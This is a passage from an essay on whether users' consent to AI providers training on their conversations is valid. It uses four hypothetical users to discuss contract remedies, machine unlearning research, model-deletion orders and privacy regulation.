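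Defenders of the welfare-based account could answer, with Scanlon, that being able to rely on a promise is part of what makes options valuable, so Ben's options are worse than they look. That seems right, but it raises again the question of what he was entitled to. They could also answer that a broken promise calls for compensation, so the provider may train on Ben's code if it pays him $200 a year. I don't find this convincing, because the provider promised not to train on his code, and Ben never agreed to release it from that promise for a sum it chose. Anthropic let its existing users refuse training and stay, so a provider can change its terms without putting anyone in Ben's position.

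Chloe's consent, by contrast, passes the baseline test, because her provider made her an offer, broke no promise and took nothing from her. But by her considered judgement, she loses $300 in the first year if she stays and $200 if she leaves.

The welfare-based account gives the better reason here. The clause is wrong because it costs her $1,200 and the companion could run without it. The baseline test relies instead on the provider never having promised to leave her conversations alone, which is strange to count in the provider's favour.

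A defender of the baseline account would probably reply that adults may make bad bargains, as Ferguson's smokers do. The provider may still be wronging Chloe, for instance by designing the app to encourage compulsive use, without her consent being invalid. This is a good defence of letting her keep the app but a weaker one of the training clause, because the smoker wants the cigarettes, while Chloe wants the companion and only puts up with the training. The verdict also depends on her figures. If the app benefited her more than the training harmed her, she could complain only about fairness.

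So a clause should have to pass both tests. This is less strict than it may seem, because a provider whose clause fails loses only that clause. Enoch warns that almost no consent would survive if every background injustice counted against it, but all four users still validly accept the service itself. Chloe's acceptance is valid because the app without training is worth $900 a year to her.

### Changing one fact

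Suppose Ana's provider removes the hidden switch and tells everyone plainly that they must accept training or leave. She now has fewer options, but her consent is clearer. She knows what the clause is, it costs her $10, and she could leave for $60. If she clicks "accept", the provider has a permission it didn't have when she had never heard of the switch.

Suppose Ben isn't entitled to the old terms, but his provider created part of his need by selling below cost until its rival closed. His next best option is now the model on his own computer, which raises his exit cost from $1,620 to $3,900. As with blocked exports, the increase matters only for clauses he would otherwise have refused. His acceptance of the $200 clause is still valid, but his acceptance of a clause that cost him $2,000 a year would be invalid if the below-cost selling was wrongful.

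A paid plan that didn't use her data for training would help Chloe, even at a much higher fee than the earlier $240 a year. Below $900 a year, the plan would be better for her than never having started, and below $1,100 it would be better than leaving. If she could afford the plan, understood the choice and still took the free version, it would be much harder to say that her options were bad. If she couldn't afford it, the verdict would stay the same.

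The verdict on Dev changes the most. If his university approves a second assistant that doesn't train on students' work and is equally good for the course, he can refuse the first one and lose almost nothing. If he still prefers the first, his consent to its training clause is valid. But if students who use the second get lower marks because the teacher wrote the exercises for the first, the second isn't a real alternative, and the university is still pressing them to accept the clause.

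### Common errors

Treating every need as coercion does not protect anyone. If Ben's reliance on his assistant invalidated his agreement to the training clause, it would also invalidate his agreement to buy an upgrade he wants.

People who treat every click as consent make the opposite mistake. A court enforced Uber's terms against Emily Wu because she ticked a box in its app, but that doesn't show that she gave valid permission.

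The provider is also not to blame for all of a user's dependence. Dev's university made the rule, so changing it may help him more than anything he could win from the provider.

### When consent fails

In contract law, a void agreement never had any legal effect, while a voidable one stands until the person it wronged cancels it. American courts usually treat an agreement made under an improper threat as voidable. This suits Ben, who wants to keep his assistant and might lose both the service and the old promise if the whole contract were void. But someone who keeps accepting the benefits after the pressure ends can lose the right to cancel. The pressure on Ben lasts as long as he relies on the service, and it isn't clear how a court would treat his months of continued use.

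The pressure on Dev comes from the university rather than the provider. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the victim of a third party's duress can cancel the contract unless the other side acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the duress, and gave something of value or relied on the deal. A provider that sold the university a campus licence would struggle to show that it had no reason to know. Dev would still have to prove that the university's rule was an improper threat, which is the harder part.

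Striking out the clause is usually the best result for the user. Under the EU's 1993 directive, an unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, and the rest of the contract continues if it can work without that term. A companion app can run without training on its users' data, so Chloe would keep her companion.

Even if one user gets a clause struck out, it may remain in everyone else's contract. Pałka (2023), in *Terms of Injustice*, argues that tolerating such clauses is undesirable on economic and democratic grounds, partly because online platforms often hold monopolies and can use people's data to shape their preferences. If that is right, regulators have a reason to act against training clauses that rest on invalid consent, without waiting for people like Chloe to sue.

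When a user's consent is invalid, the provider should stop training on the user's conversations, remove them from the datasets for future models and delete any copies it kept only for training. These steps are fairly easy, but removing the data's effect from a model already trained on it is much harder.

### Removing data from a trained model

The sure way to remove someone's data from a model is to retrain it without that data, which is very expensive. Researchers have therefore developed "machine unlearning", which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data.

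Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven unlearning methods on whether the model forgot the data, whether it kept its other knowledge, whether an outsider could tell from its answers what it had forgotten, and whether the provider could produce evidence of the deletion. No method passed all four tests. In their main comparison, only one method kept the model's other knowledge, and an outsider could still tell what that model had forgotten. This would matter to Chloe, because a noticeable gap in the model's answers can reveal that it was trained on her data and that she asked the company to remove it.

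Tiwary and colleagues then added two steps of their own, which greatly improved the scores for evidence and for secrecy. However, their system still uses the original model to draft answers, then rejects drafts that contain the forgotten material. The provider would therefore still hold a model trained on Chloe's conversations. The provider also calculates the evidence, so she would have to trust it or an auditor with access to both models.

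Data that seems to have been removed from a model may still be inside it. Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, invented 400 people with birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers. They trained a model to memorise these details, then used five unlearning methods to remove some of them. After one of the methods, the model answered direct questions with nonsense, but the researchers could still recover up to 97% of the postcodes. They had full access to the model, which a stranger using a chat window lacks, and they had deliberately made it memorise the details. Even so, a provider can't show it has removed Ben's code just by showing that the model no longer repeats it.

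*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between deleting a record, blocking an answer and removing the record's influence on the model. An assistant may also keep information outside the model, in its memory of past conversations, in caches and in search indexes. Even if a provider removed all influence of Chloe's data from the model, her companion could bring up her health again from its stored notes.

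Developers told the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that retraining a model to remove personal data would be impractical or infeasible, and that they preferred to filter its output. Civil society groups replied that developers who can't uphold people's rights are acting unlawfully and must retrain their models, according to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*. A filter might give Chloe most of what she wants, if her main fear is that strangers will learn about her family. It would do less for Ben, because a model that has learned from his code can help his competitors without repeating it.

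### Orders to delete a model

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy a model. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, which *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* defines as the destruction of models tainted by illegality. The FTC first used it in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, which had taken data from Facebook users. In 2021 the FTC gave Everalbum 90 days to destroy any models it had built with illegally collected user data, according to the law firm Mintz (2024).

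South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, issued a similar order in January 2025. To help build the model behind the payment scores, Kakao Pay had given Alipay data on about 16 million users without their consent. The regulator fined Kakao Pay and ordered Alipay to destroy the model, "to address the root cause" of the violations (PIPC, 2025). The Seoul court's ruling in June 2026 concerned the sanctions on Kakao Pay, not the order to Alipay.

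The FTC may now be using the remedy less. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which gave users' photos to the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train facial recognition. The settlement didn't require anyone to delete data. According to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*, the commissioner Mark Meador said on the same day that all options remained available but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". Clarifai nevertheless told officials in April that it had deleted 3 million photos, which it had held for almost twelve years, and the models it had trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

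These cases are a weak guide to what would happen to a general assistant. A company can give up a payment score without much harm to anyone else, but millions of people would lose their assistant if a provider had to destroy it because of Ben's code. The EDPB (2024) considered unlawfully trained models in an opinion requested by the Irish regulator. Authorities may impose a fine, restrict the processing, or order a company to erase part or all of the dataset or the model, according to Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed with unlawfully processed personal data* (2024). They must consider whether a measure is proportionate, including whether the company could retrain the model instead.

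For one user, the proportionate remedy is probably to delete the stored data, keep it out of the next model and pay compensation. If a provider had trained on the conversations of millions of people without valid consent, an order to retrain would be much easier to justify. Providers replace their models often, so a regulator could require them to train the next one without those conversations and retire the old one by a fixed date. The next model might still contain traces of them if the provider trained it on the old model's answers, and Pistilli and Trevelin warn that even retraining may leave residual effects.

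### Using the data on other grounds

A provider can sometimes justify using someone's data without their consent. If Dev's acceptance is invalid, the provider may still process his questions, because that is how it gives him the answers he asked for. A provider may also review a conversation in which someone seems to be planning an attack, whatever that person agreed to. The justification for that review covers only what the provider needs to protect other people, not training its next product on the conversation.

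On Wolmarans and Voorhoeve's account, good enough options can themselves justify the use of someone's data. This could justify training on Ana's recipes if she never noticed the switch but could easily have found it. It can't justify what Chloe's provider does, because her options aren't good enough.

In Europe, the main alternative to consent is legitimate interests, which the Council's version of the Digital Omnibus would confirm as a basis for AI training in a new Article 88bis. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council also added safeguards for training on sensitive data. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

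The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the plan "digital expropriation". It argues that the Council's safeguards mostly refer to rights and duties that would apply anyway, such as the right to object, and that the rule would cover people who were never customers of an AI company. The right to object is of little use to people who don't know that a company holds their data.

Some uses aren't allowed even on this basis. On 4 December 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology companies in Europe, announced that several of them had dropped plans to train on private messages that their AI agents could read. Training on private communications is "not compliant with the GDPR", according to its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026). One reason is that the people who wrote to the user probably don't know that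 an agent is reading their messages. The statement concerns email and direct messages, not ordinary conversations with a chatbot. But if Ben pastes a client's email into his assistant, the client is in much the same position.

Regulators don't have a complete answer either. The ICO persuaded ten leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to change or promise to change their data protection practices, for example by explaining more clearly how they use people's data. But the ICO also admitted that current training methods make it technically hard to comply with UK law, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* (2026).

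A provider that has another good reason to use the data should give that reason and not ask for consent as well. If it asks and then goes ahead whatever people answer, it has misled them about whether they had a choice.

### What providers can do, and what it costs

The most useful measure is to ask about training separately from the rest of the contract, with nothing selected in advance and no training if the user doesn't answer. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) similarly recommends that AI assistants in encrypted messaging apps be off by default, with choices that are clear, specific and easy to change later. It also points out that a conversation may need the consent of everyone in it. That requirement would be hard to meet for chatbots, because the people users write about aren't there to ask.

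This may lose the provider a lot of data, since Twitch's own product chief expected nobody to opt in. The provider could recover some of it by paying users. In the earlier example, a user's conversations were worth $40 a year to the provider on average. If it took $20 a year off the price for people who allow training, Ana would accept, because training costs her $10, and Ben and Chloe would refuse. The discount also works as a charge for refusing, but it puts $20 of pressure on Ben instead of $1,620. However, the data would become less representative, because people with confidential work or private troubles would be the most likely to refuse.

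People who refuse should get the same service. Otherwise the provider can recreate the pressure by giving them a slower model or a shorter memory. Equal service takes away the provider's strongest means of persuasion and lets people who refuse benefit from a model that others helped to improve. That would be a serious objection if nearly everyone refused, but the six services that Pandit and colleagues studied already serve people who opt out of training.

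Letting users export their data makes it easier for them to leave, though this helps Ben much more than Chloe. The provider has to build the export tool and will lose some customers it would otherwise have kept.

Providers could also ask for consent again after six months or a year. Chloe accepted her app's terms before she knew what she would tell it, and she would understand the choice much better the second time. But she would also be attached to the app by then, so her consent would be better informed without being any freer. Asking again helps only if she can refuse and keep her companion, and if the provider asks on an ordinary settings page and not through the character. Too many requests would teach people to click without reading, so a provider should ask again only after a long interval or a real change in how it uses the data.

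Users can bargain better in groups. Dev's university can threaten to take its whole contract elsewhere, though it would probably have to give up some of its discount to keep students' work out of training. Kyi and colleagues describe research on "data strikes", in which many people withhold their data together to gain leverage over a company. They also cite a study in which people who negotiated privacy settings with one another reached agreement in 97.5% of the scenarios, in a little over three minutes on average. A group and a company would find it much harder to agree, because their interests differ more.

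A browser signal such as Global Privacy Control, which sends the user's preference to every website, takes much less effort. But Kyi and colleagues note that Chrome and Safari don't offer it and that it can't distinguish between different uses of data. Ben could join a freelancers' association that negotiates for its members. Chloe has no employer or university to speak for her, and other users of her app may not want anyone to know they use it.
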